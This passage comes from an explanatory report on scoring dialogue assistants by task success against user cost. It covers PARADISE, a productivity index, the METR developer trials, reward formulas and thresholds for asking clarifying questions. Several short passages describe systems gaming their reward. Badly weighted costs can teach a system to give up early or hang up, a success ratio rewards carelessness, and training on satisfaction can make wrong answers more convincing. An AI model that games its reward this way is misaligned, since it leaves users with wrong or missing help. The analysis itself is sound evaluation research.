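Researchers disagree about what would fix the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand. It argues that larger models won't be enough and adds a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovers much of the loss without a second component, by training a model to hold back in the middle turns and to match, at the end, the answer it would have given to the complete request. The paper concludes that this kind of loss is "largely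 closeable", which suggests that the models already had the ability but lacked the right training.

### Ratings of whole sessions

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) examines whether people rate a session lower, just after finishing it, when it cost them more. Three of its four tasks come from Collaborative Gym, a collection of sessions in which people worked with an agent that could search and edit shared documents. People planned trips (112 sessions), analysed tables of data (69) or wrote the related-work section of a research paper (47). The main analysis covers the 184 sessions that produced a finished result. For the fourth task, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a set of chat logs and submitted a chart, code and a short interpretation.

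Imai and colleagues calculate the cost of a session from its text:

cost = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

Each agent token counts half as much as a user token because reading is faster than writing. If each word in the letter example is one token, assistant A's conversation totals 80 + 0.5 × 1,440 = 800 and B's totals 20 + 0.5 × 504 = 272. A's total is 2.9 times B's, close to the ratio of 3.1 in minutes. At the speeds in that example, though, reading a word takes only a sixth as long as typing it, so a weight of one half is high for estimating time. The exact weight doesn't matter much, because sessions stayed in broadly the same order when Imai and colleagues counted only user tokens, counted only turns, or gave agent tokens up to twice the weight of user tokens.

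A language model scored the quality of each result from 1 to 5 against a rubric. A travel plan earned a 5 if it was realistic, respected the user's preferences and named the flights, hotels and restaurants. Two of the researchers also scored a sample, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for Collaborative Gym and 0.74 for the charts. Their agreement with each other was 0.81.

The index of productivity combines the two:

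productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

Here z is how many standard deviations a session is above or below the average for its task. If a session's quality is one standard deviation above average and its cost is half a standard deviation below average, it scores 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The index adapts PARADISE, a 1997 method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems.

The formula contains an implicit cost weight, because one standard deviation of cost cancels one of quality. That weight depends on which sessions are in the sample. A few enormous conversations increase the standard deviation of cost and shrink the penalty for all the others. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings hold under other weights.

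Among travel plans with the top quality score, the shortest session used 854 tokens and the longest 60,324, a 70-fold difference. These are the two extremes, and the user in the longest session may have skipped much of the agent's output, so the range in human effort is probably narrower. Plans with the same score on a five-point scale can also differ in quality. Even so, readers can tell almost nothing about the effort a session took from its quality score alone.

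More interaction went with better results on some tasks and worse on others. The correlation between quality and cost was +0.55 for related-work sections, +0.27 for travel plans, −0.13 for data tables and −0.48 for charts. Imai and colleagues suggest that writing about research benefits from elaboration, while a long session on a chart is often a sign of trouble. A single penalty on length would treat both alike. The correlations don't show that extra turns improved the writing, because careful users may both write more messages and produce better text.

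The users' own ratings are the most direct test. Imai and colleagues calculated how each of six measures correlated with cost among sessions of similar judged quality. A rating that took effort into account would correlate negatively with cost.

| What users rated | Sessions | Correlation with judged quality | Correlation with cost, holding judged quality fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome (Collaborative Gym) | 155 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
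| Communication (Collaborative Gym) | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction (Collaborative Gym) | 184 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Speed (charts) | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness (charts) | 42 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the result (charts) | 42 | 0.00 | +0.41 |

Satisfaction fell as cost rose, confidence rose, and the other four ratings had no statistically significant correlation with cost. Imai and colleagues think that people focus on the result when asked about quality, but also consider how unpleasant it was to get there when asked about satisfaction. They interpret the rise in confidence as a sign of commitment, because people value what they have worked for. A less troubling explanation is that users who spent longer checking their charts had good reason to feel confident.

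The null results are weak evidence that users ignore cost. In a sample of 42, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be distinguishable from zero, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The estimate for confidence is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

Users' ratings hardly correlated with the language model's quality scores (third column of the table), even when users rated the quality of the outcome. The users may have judged poorly, or they may have known things about their needs that the rubric left out. If the rubric missed what mattered to them, holding its score fixed doesn't hold real quality fixed, and the correlations with cost are harder to interpret.

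### Who does the clarifying?

Imai and colleagues also compared the dialogue in the most and least productive quarters of the sessions, 59 in each. They looked for probing questions, which redirect or clarify the work, and for repairs of misunderstandings. GPT-5.1 labelled the messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with two people's labels.

In productive sessions, 44% of the agent's turns contained probing, compared with 27% in unproductive ones. The difference was similar in the first 30% of the session, at 48% and 31%. Users in unproductive sessions did more of the clarifying themselves. They made 0.83 repairs per session, compared with 0.22 in productive sessions, and asked about twice as many follow-up questions. Imai and colleagues conclude that an agent's question takes a little effort at the beginning but can spare the user repairs later.

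This pattern arises partly because the index counts cost against productivity, so the productive quarter consists largely of short sessions. Agents asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, but these made up a higher percentage of turns in productive sessions because those sessions had fewer turns. The users' extra follow-up questions are also roughly what one would expect from longer conversations.

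Session length doesn't easily explain the difference in repairs. Unproductive sessions had nearly four times as many repairs as productive ones but were less than twice as long, judging by the figures for all kinds of deliberate slowdown. This fits the idea that early misunderstandings cause much of the extra effort. But some users may also have arrived with clearer goals, which made the agent's questions easy to answer and repairs unnecessary. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that varies when the agent asks questions could separate the two explanations.

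### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong even about whether an AI tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. For those tasks, developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

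Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A task that needed 60 minutes without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it had taken 48.

The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, yet they didn't notice the slowdown those times showed. They could report how long a task took, but to judge the effect of AI they also had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Someone who rates a conversation has the same difficulty. The user who corrected assistant A's letter twice never finds out that one question from assistant B would have made the corrections unnecessary.

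The slowdown itself doesn't generalise well. In a randomised trial of 96 Google engineers, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*) found that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The tools have also improved. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new participants took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

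METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Others struggled to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

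The refusals also suggest that measuring only time misses some of AI's value to developers. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI makes work less tiring, a developer may reasonably prefer it even when it saves no time, and a favourable rating could reflect the easier work as well as a mistake about speed.

### Correctness, tone and harm

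Time and token counts don't show whether a letter is accurate, rude or defamatory. A conversation in which a patient accepts a wrong answer after one message takes little time and few tokens. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend expert ratings of quality for medical and mental-health support, where recognising an error or a danger takes professional knowledge. For customer service, they suggest asking users whether they got what they wanted. They also point out that a tutor who gives away the answer saves the student time but defeats the purpose of the lesson.

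Raters can judge responses better if they have the right materials. For *MA-RLHF* (2024), a paper on a training method, annotators judging factual accuracy received source documents to check the answers against. Even then, judgements of quality are noisy. Several annotators comparing responses for the same paper agreed on 64% of the summaries and 72% of the dialogue responses, in samples of 50 each.

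Judgements of harm can be unstable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up an opinion on the spot because the form requires one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a reason to choose and test raters more carefully. Their judgement is still needed, because the length of a conversation doesn't show whether it was harmful.

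A score that includes cost still needs ratings. The productivity index takes its quality term from a language model's rubric scores, and Imai and colleagues had to compare those scores with human scores before trusting them.

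## How have task success and cost been combined in one score?

Designers of spoken dialogue systems could measure success and cost long before they knew how to weigh one against the other. In 1995 Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave out Italian train times. The first agent asked the caller to answer yes or no to confirm what it had heard. The second mentioned the city in its next question and left the caller to object if the city was wrong. The first agent completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

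In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed weighting task success and costs by how much each contributes to users' satisfaction. Researchers measure success and several kinds of cost in each conversation, ask users how satisfied they were, and use these data to calculate the weights. The resulting formula can score later conversations without a survey.

### Success as a table of facts

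PARADISE represents a task as a table of the facts that user and system must exchange. Walker and colleagues use a simplified train timetable:

| Fact | Possible values | Correct value in one test call |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of the day | morning, evening | evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | 8 pm |

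The caller supplies the first three facts and the system supplies the last. If all four values are right at the end, the call counts as a complete success, regardless of how the conversation reached them. In the sample dialogues, the careful agent needs 23 utterances (counting both sides) and the quick agent needs 10, but both calls end with the same correct table.

To score a set of calls, researchers compare the values that callers and system actually exchanged with the correct ones. Some would match by luck, and more often where there are only two options than where there are four. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

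κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the paper's invented data, P(E) is 0.079. The careful agent gets 79.5% of values right, so its kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777. The quick agent gets 59% right and has a kappa of 0.555.

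The correction for chance depends on how researchers set up the table. Pooling all four facts makes a chance match look rarer than it is, because a system that misrecognizes a city will usually confuse it with another city, not a departure time. For departure cities alone, P(E) rises to 0.265, and 78% correct gives a kappa of only 0.70.

### Costs, normalization and weights

Costs can be anything a designer wants to reduce, such as minutes, turns or repairs. The sample call with the careful agent contains 10 repair utterances, and the call with the quick agent contains one. In that one, the caller corrects the city and adds that the train should leave in the evening. Walker and colleagues count it as half a repair because it serves two purposes.

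Seconds, utterances and kappa are on different scales, so each measure is converted to standard deviations from its average:

N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

A call of 23 utterances, in a sample with an average of 38.6 and a standard deviation of 18.9, has a normalized length of −0.83. The score for a conversation is then:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

The cᵢ are the costs, the wᵢ are their weights, and α is the weight of success. Linear regression finds the weights that best predict users' satisfaction.

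The paper works through an example with 16 invented users, eight for each agent:

| Average per user | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scores run from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |

Regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It excludes the total number of utterances, partly because that measure is almost redundant, having a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. Success and repairs together account for 92% of the variance in users' satisfaction scores.

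Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The careful agent scores −0.44 on average and the quick agent 0.44. The careful agent's higher kappa raises its score by about 0.10, but its extra repairs lower it by about 0.54. With so few users, the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07), and because the data are invented, they can't show which design is better.

Normalized weights are hard to interpret, but the table of 16 users makes it possible to convert them to the original units. The standard deviation is about 0.35 for kappa and 12.3 for repairs. With these weights, one repair utterance therefore cancels about 0.055 of kappa, and about 18 repairs would cancel the whole difference between chance and perfect success. This cost weight is like the one in the letter example, except that it comes from users' ratings instead of a developer's decision.

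Walker and colleagues warn against using a formula fitted to one system on another without further tests. They also note that their success measure treats every correct answer as equally good, so an agent gets no extra credit for finding an express train when a slow one would also fit the request.

### What real callers cared about

*Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent* (Litman, Pan and Walker, 1998) tried the method on TOOT, a telephone agent for American train times. Twelve researchers who hadn't worked on TOOT each carried out four tasks. Half used a version that read out matching trains three at a time, and the rest used one that summarised the options and offered to narrow or widen the search.

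Three measures predicted satisfaction: whether callers thought they had completed the task, how well the system recognised their speech, and how often they interrupted it. Together they explained 47% of the variance. Elapsed time and the number of turns did not significantly improve the prediction.

Callers believed they had succeeded in 39 of the 48 calls, but had actually succeeded in only 27. So in a quarter of the calls, the caller hung up without knowing they had wrong information. Perceived success, rather than actual success, was the useful predictor of satisfaction.

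Interruptions made conversations worse partly because callers sometimes cut TOOT off to save time and missed the part of the prompt that would have shown them a speech recognition error.

People may care about speed mainly when nothing more annoying has happened. Elapsed time was a significant predictor among the 39 calls that users thought successful. It was also significant in the 11 calls with perfect speech recognition, although 11 calls are very few for a regression with four predictors.

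Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), compared these results with those for ELVIS, an agent that read people their email over the phone. Elapsed time was a significant predictor for ELVIS and for the two sets of calls combined, but speech recognition had a larger weight in both analyses. The researchers suggest that people judge elapsed time poorly and instead notice confusion and requests to repeat themselves. The developers in METR's trial later misjudged their time similarly.

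In 2000, Walker reported in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* that a formula derived from a larger set of ELVIS calls explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. So in both systems, more than half of the variation came from something the researchers hadn't measured or from differences in how people fill in surveys.

### Do the weights hold for other systems?

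Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), found different predictors of satisfaction in two similar experiments, which suggests that a cost's effect on satisfaction is not stable. The experiments tested a telephone weather service with 76 and 68 users. In both, a hidden person interpreted what callers said, which removed speech recognition errors. That person also chose the system's responses in the first experiment, while a program chose them in the second.

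| | Significant predictors of satisfaction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose the responses | Number of "no data available" responses (−0.69), number of responses steering the caller to available data (−0.16) | 58% |
| Program chose the responses | Share of responses checking earlier information (−0.30), elapsed time (−0.23), kappa (+0.18) | 26% |

The formulas share no predictors, although the service and the survey were the same. Both percentages also overstate how well the method works, because Hajdinjak and Mihelič had removed about a tenth of the data as outliers. With the outliers included, the models explained 44% and 18%.

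They also warn that when two predictors are strongly correlated, small changes in the data can shift the weights a great deal, so researchers should remove one of them. They add that satisfaction has to be normalized too, which earlier papers had not mentioned, and that the predictions then have to be converted back to the original scale. In the example with 16 users, the caller in the careful agent's sample dialogue has a performance of 0.83, which converts to a predicted satisfaction of 4.3. The caller's actual score was 4.

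PARADISE adds up survey answers about the system's voice, its pace, how easy the task was and whether the person would use the system again. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Kate Hone and Robert Graham's objection that such a sum is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same thing. In the weather experiments, different questions had different predictors, and for some questions the model explained less than 10% of the variance.

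*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to 76 calls in which library patrons asked human librarians for a book, with 50 candidate predictors. The share of requests that succeeded was among the best predictors in 50 of the calls, but not in the 26 set aside as a test. In the test calls, the best predictors included requests for no particular book and moments when both people talked at once while discussing something else. Passonneau and colleagues think such overlaps may be a sign of rapport.

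In the call with the lowest success rate, the librarian identified only 62.5% of the books, yet the patron seemed very satisfied (4.7 out of 5). Working out together what to read can be worth the time even when it often fails. However, two annotators guessed the patrons' satisfaction from the recordings, and their scores ranged only from 3.8 to 4.7, which leaves little variation to explain.

The study also shows how easily this kind of regression can fit noise. The best model used 30 predictors for 50 calls and explained 91% of the variance, but 30 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 61%. Passonneau and colleagues attribute the unstable weights partly to having so many variables and so few calls.

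Satisfaction is hard to predict by other methods too. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model that predicted task success with 94.7% accuracy but satisfaction with only 34.4%.

### PARADISE applied to a coding assistant

Speech recognition errors, which dominated the early results, don't affect people who type to a language model. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used PARADISE to find out what matters to these users. They asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant to help them judge whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. Two experts had already worked out the correct answers. After quality checks, 34 conversations remained, averaging 12 turns each.

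The assistant was often wrong. Its verdicts on whether a requirement was met had an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 means no errors, and it did even worse at pointing to the relevant code. The programmers still agreed with its answers 91% to 94% of the time. In one case, the assistant cited the code for resetting passwords when the requirement was about creating them, and the participant strongly agreed.

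The satisfaction formula started with 21 candidate predictors and ended with three:

Satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(responses giving data) + 0.422 × N(proactive responses)

All measures are in standard deviations, and the formula explains roughly 40% of the variance. Users preferred short responses and an assistant that took the initiative. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues interpret the middle term as a dislike of "information-dumping". But almost every turn contained a response giving data, and the count of such responses correlated so strongly with the number of turns (0.98) that the researchers removed the number of turns. The term could just as well mean that users disliked long conversations, in which case they did take cost into account.

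The formula doesn't include task success, which was the last predictor to be dropped (p = 0.134). In a sample of 32 conversations, a moderate effect could easily miss the significance threshold, so the study doesn't establish that correctness had no effect on satisfaction. The high agreement with wrong answers is stronger evidence that users couldn't tell when the assistant was wrong.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an assistant on their formula. They expect such training would make wrong answers more convincing without making them rarer.

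### What satisfaction leaves out

This warning applies to any score whose weights come from satisfaction. Regression gives a measure a large weight if satisfaction changes with it, so anything users don't notice will get a weight close to zero, however much it matters to them later. The 12 TOOT callers with wrong train times couldn't rate the system lower for the error, because they would have found out about it at the station, after the survey.

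The same is true of costs. If people misjudge how long a conversation took, the weight of elapsed time will be too small, and an assistant trained on the formula will waste more of their time than they would accept if they knew how long it was taking. Time spent checking an answer gets no weight, because it comes after the rating.

Measuring success objectively doesn't solve the problem, because user satisfaction still determines the weight α. The 1997 paper measures actual success with kappa, but when users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, α comes out near zero and kappa has almost no influence on the score. In practice, researchers made the problem worse by replacing kappa with perceived success, because perceived success predicted satisfaction better.

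Developers can avoid this by choosing the weights themselves, as Imai and colleagues did for their productivity index, but then they have to defend their judgement of how much a user's time is worth. Satisfaction is still useful for detecting costs that developers hadn't thought of, such as the effort of repeating oneself.

### Learning from a cost written by hand

With a score for each conversation, a program can search for the behaviour that raises it. Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert described how to do this in a paper of 2000, using a cost function that the designer writes. Their simplest example is a system that has to get a day and a month from a caller:

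cost = Wᵢ × exchanges + Wₑ × wrong values + W_f × missing values

The system can ask for the date in one question, or ask for the day and the month separately. Separate questions take one more exchange, but the speech recogniser makes fewer mistakes when it only has to listen for a day or a month. The extra exchange pays off if:

2 × (error rate with one question − error rate with two) × Wₑ > Wᵢ

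Suppose the error rate per value is 15% with one question and 5% with two. The left side is then 0.2 × Wₑ, so two questions are better if a wrong value is weighted more heavily than five exchanges. The system could also hang up immediately, which leaves both values missing but avoids the exchanges. If the designer sets W_f too low, hanging up is the best policy.

For a more realistic travel system, Levin and her colleagues used a simulated user that exchanged meanings rather than speech with the system. As Walker recounts, the system learned not to search the database until it knew many of the caller's requirements. Nobody had programmed this rule, which followed from the costs.

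### An email agent trained on satisfaction

Walker trained ELVIS with real callers and a PARADISE score. Seventy-three people each made three calls, during which ELVIS picked at random among several ways of behaving. It could lead the conversation with narrow questions or leave the initiative to the caller, and it had three ways to summarise a mailbox and three ways to handle several matching messages. The 219 calls gave this formula:

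Performance = 0.27 × N(perceived success) + 0.54 × N(speech recognition) − 0.09 × N(interruptions) + 0.15 × N(rejections)

Rejections are the times when ELVIS said it hadn't understood. Their positive weight is surprising, but a rejection may annoy people less than an action based on a misunderstanding. The formula has no term for time or turns because neither was a significant predictor. Walker also doubted that such measures would carry over to other tasks, since harder tasks take longer.

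Each call received one score at the end, and the training algorithm worked backwards from that score. The value of a choice was the average value of the situations it led to, assuming that ELVIS made the best choice in each. Walker described the conversation with 18 possible states, which allowed more than a million policies. Judging by the calls, the best choices were to lead the conversation, read out the first matching message straight away, and give short summaries.

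Six new people then made three calls each to the trained version:

| Average per call | Training, all calls | Training, ELVIS leads | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| Perceived success | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 339 | 369 |
| User turns | 20.0 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Speech recognition score | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Satisfaction rose by a statistically significant 4.2 points (p = 0.047), while calls became 18% longer. The score didn't include time, so the training didn't penalize long calls. Whether this was a bad outcome depends on how much the extra minute mattered to callers, which the formula doesn't measure.

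Training may not explain all of the improvement. Speech recognition has by far the largest weight in the formula, and it didn't get better. Interruptions, which lower the score, became more frequent. The formula therefore predicts little of the rise in satisfaction, and six new callers may have been easier to please.

### Rewards for success, with or without a charge per turn

In 2002, Satinder Singh and colleagues described an experiment that instead left satisfaction out of the reward. It used NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey. During training, 54 people made 311 calls while NJFun randomly varied when it confirmed what callers had said and how freely they could speak. The reward was 1 if the system searched for exactly what the caller's task specified and −1 if it didn't. The success rate rose from 52% in training to 64% in 124 test calls by 21 other people, a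 difference of borderline statistical significance. Callers' opinions of the system didn't improve significantly.

The two experiments suggest that training improves the outcomes that the reward measures but may not improve others. ELVIS learned from a satisfaction score, and callers became more satisfied but spent longer on the phone. NJFun learned from task success and succeeded more often, but people didn't like it noticeably better. Both test groups were small, so this reading is tentative.

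Later researchers mostly settled on a simple reward that includes both success and length. A 2013 review by Steve Young and colleagues covers systems of this kind, which typically used a reward such as:

reward = 20 × success − number of turns

Success is 1 or 0. Dividing the formula by 20 gives the whole-conversation reward from the letter example, with a cost weight of 0.05 per turn, so each turn is worth five percentage points of success. A drawback is that a system does better to give up early on a difficult task that it expects to take 25 turns. A call that succeeds after 25 turns earns 20 − 25 = −5, whereas one that fails after 2 turns earns −2.

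The researcher also has to know whether the call succeeded. In an experiment this is easy because participants receive a task, but ordinary callers don't say in advance what they want. Asking them after every call is tiresome, and their answers are often unreliable.

Pei-Hao Su and colleagues (2016) reduced how often users were asked whether a conversation had succeeded by learning the success term while the system was in use. A neural network condensed each conversation into a list of numbers, and a second model used these to estimate how likely the user was to call the conversation a success. The second model also estimated its own uncertainty, and the system asked the user only when that uncertainty was high. In 850 conversations with paid volunteers looking for restaurants, the system asked about 150 times and learned about as well as one that asked every time.

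This approach saves users effort, but it trains the model on what people believe about the outcome. The 12 mistaken TOOT callers would have said their calls went well, and the model would have learned to reward calls like theirs.

### Difference, ratio or cheapest success

PARADISE and the reward for turns both subtract cost from success. Developers could also divide success by cost, or count cost only when the task succeeded. The choice can change which assistant scores higher. Suppose assistant E succeeds in 90% of conversations and takes 8 minutes on average, while assistant F succeeds in 80% and takes 2.6 minutes.

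| Form of the score | E | F | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success − 0.05 × minutes | 0.50 | 0.67 | F |
| Success − 0.01 × minutes | 0.82 | 0.77 | E |
| Success ÷ minutes | 0.11 | 0.31 | F |
| Cheapest with at least 85% success | qualifies | fails | E |
| Cheapest with at least 75% success | 8 minutes | 2.6 minutes | F |

A ratio needs no cost weight. It is also easy to interpret when users can try again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time until one works is minutes divided by success rate, which is 8.9 minutes for E and 3.3 for F. But a system that failed to understand a request once will often fail again, and users who don't notice a failure won't retry. The ratio also rewards carelessness. An assistant that takes 0.2 minutes and succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.5 successes per minute, higher than both E and F.

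The ratio also works poorly as a score for single conversations. Every failure scores zero, whether it took one minute or an hour. Successes that take one and two minutes differ by 0.5, while successes that take 30 and 60 minutes differ by less than 0.02. An assistant trained on this score would gain most from making short conversations shorter and almost nothing from shortening very long ones.

Picking the lowest-cost success makes sense when failure is unacceptable. If an assistant attempts the same task several times in training, developers can rank every success above every failure and use cost only to order the successes. This prevents the assistant from saving time by giving up. But it also ranks an hour of work that barely succeeds above an honest admission, after ten seconds, that the assistant can't do the task, and many users would prefer the quick admission.

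Comparing average costs among successful conversations can also mislead. Suppose one assistant completes only easy tasks, at 2 minutes each, while another completes the same easy tasks at the same speed and an equal number of hard ones at 10 minutes each. The second assistant averages 6 minutes per success, three times as long as the first, even though they are equally fast on the tasks both complete. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the assistants on the same tasks.

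The difference has neither defect. It counts time in failed conversations as well as successful ones, and an extra minute lowers the score by the same amount in a short conversation as in a long one. That may be too simple for users whose patience runs out, but developers can replace minutes with a cost that grows faster later in the conversation. They do have to choose the cost weight openly, but the minimum success rate in the table requires the same kind of decision, since moving it from 85% to 75% changes the winner.

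### What the cost weight decides

E succeeds more often than F by 10 percentage points and takes 5.4 minutes longer. The two are equal when the extra minutes cancel the extra success:

cost weight = (0.90 − 0.80) / (8 − 2.6) = 0.0185 per minute

E is better only if a minute of the user's time is worth less than about 1.9 percentage points of success. At the weight of 0.05 used for the letter, F is clearly better.

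The weight is easier to judge when inverted, as minutes per success instead of percentage points per minute. One divided by 0.0185 is 54, so E is the better choice if a success is worth more than 54 minutes of the user's time. That seems too much for a routine letter, which the user can write by hand in perhaps 30 minutes if the assistant fails. Counting that work, E takes 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 11 minutes on average and F takes 2.6 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.6. For a tax return that would take a day to redo, E's extra reliability is easily worth the additional 5.4 minutes.

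A single weight for all conversations will therefore be wrong for many of them, making an assistant too hasty with tax returns or too slow with letters. Developers could set the weight by type of task, or estimate it from how long people take to do the task themselves.

This method works only for failures that the user notices and can correct. If the letter gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and nobody spots the mistake, the time needed to rewrite the letter doesn't measure the harm.

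## When is a question worth the user's time?

The scores described so far measure a conversation after it has ended. During the conversation, the assistant has to decide whether to act on its best guess or ask the user first. A question always takes a little of the user's time, but a wrong guess may take much more.

Designers of mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the system may take the next step, faced this choice long before language models. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Eric Horvitz gives the example of a travel system that asks which city the user wants to fly to but also lets the user interrupt to add a side trip.

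### LookOut, a calendar assistant

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out twelve design principles, several of which concern the user's time. A system should allow that it may have misjudged what the user wants, and should act only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected drawbacks. When in doubt it can ask, but it has to consider how much the question would bother the user. It should also choose a suitable time to step in, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and make it easy for the user to start, correct or dismiss it.

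Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program added to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that the user will want to check the calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, asks whether the user would like help, or does nothing. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it keeps learning from what the user does.

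LookOut has a simple remedy for each kind of mistake. If it can't tell which day a message refers to, it shows the whole week instead of guessing. If the user ignores its question, the question disappears after a while, but it stays longer when the user probably wants help. If LookOut fails to offer help when it should, the user can click an icon to start it.

To decide when LookOut should offer help, Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over long messages, so LookOut waits longer before offering help with those. Horvitz doesn't report testing whether people schedule meetings faster with LookOut, so the lasting contribution is its method for choosing what to do.

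### From four outcomes to two thresholds

Suppose first that LookOut can only act or do nothing. The user either wants to schedule something or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

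expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Acting is better above the value of p at which the two are equal. Solving for that value gives the threshold p*:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here the harm is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), which is what the user loses when LookOut acts without being wanted. The benefit is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), which is what the user gains when LookOut acts and is wanted. The following utilities are invented, and include asking as a third option:

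| What LookOut does | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Without the option of asking, harm and benefit are both 0.6, so LookOut should act when p is above 50%. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted calendar but slower than a wanted one. Comparing asking with each of the other options gives two thresholds. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask between 20% and 71%, and act above 71%.

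If people found the question irritating enough, LookOut should never ask it. For example, if the utilities of asking fell to 0.7 and 0.6, asking would be worth 0.65 at a probability of 50%, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.7.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted calendar does more harm to a user concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. Horvitz notes that a hurried user loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Users could change the utilities in LookOut or set the two thresholds directly.

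### Should the assistant ask before writing the letter?

In the letter example the user certainly wants a letter, so the only doubt is about what it should say. An assistant that drafts at once takes 2 minutes of the user's time if its first guess is right and 8 if it is wrong. With probability p of a right guess, the average is:

2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p minutes

Asking first takes 2.6 minutes. Asking is therefore faster whenever p is below 0.9.

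An assistant that is 80% sure should still ask, since drafting at once would take 3.2 minutes on average. The threshold for drafting without asking is this high because the question takes only 0.6 minutes, whereas a wrong start wastes 6. That difference would also help explain why agents in Imai and colleagues' productive sessions probed early.

Other situations need two more details. Let c be the cost of the question, L the extra time lost to a wrong start, and s the chance that the answer settles the doubt. If the answer doesn't settle it, the assistant has to guess as before. Asking pays when:

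p < 1 − c / (s × L)

| Situation | c | L | s | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original letter | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The question is poor and settles the doubt half the time | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Each message interrupts other work, costing an extra minute | 1.6 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The user skims a quarter of the wrong draft and corrects it once | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
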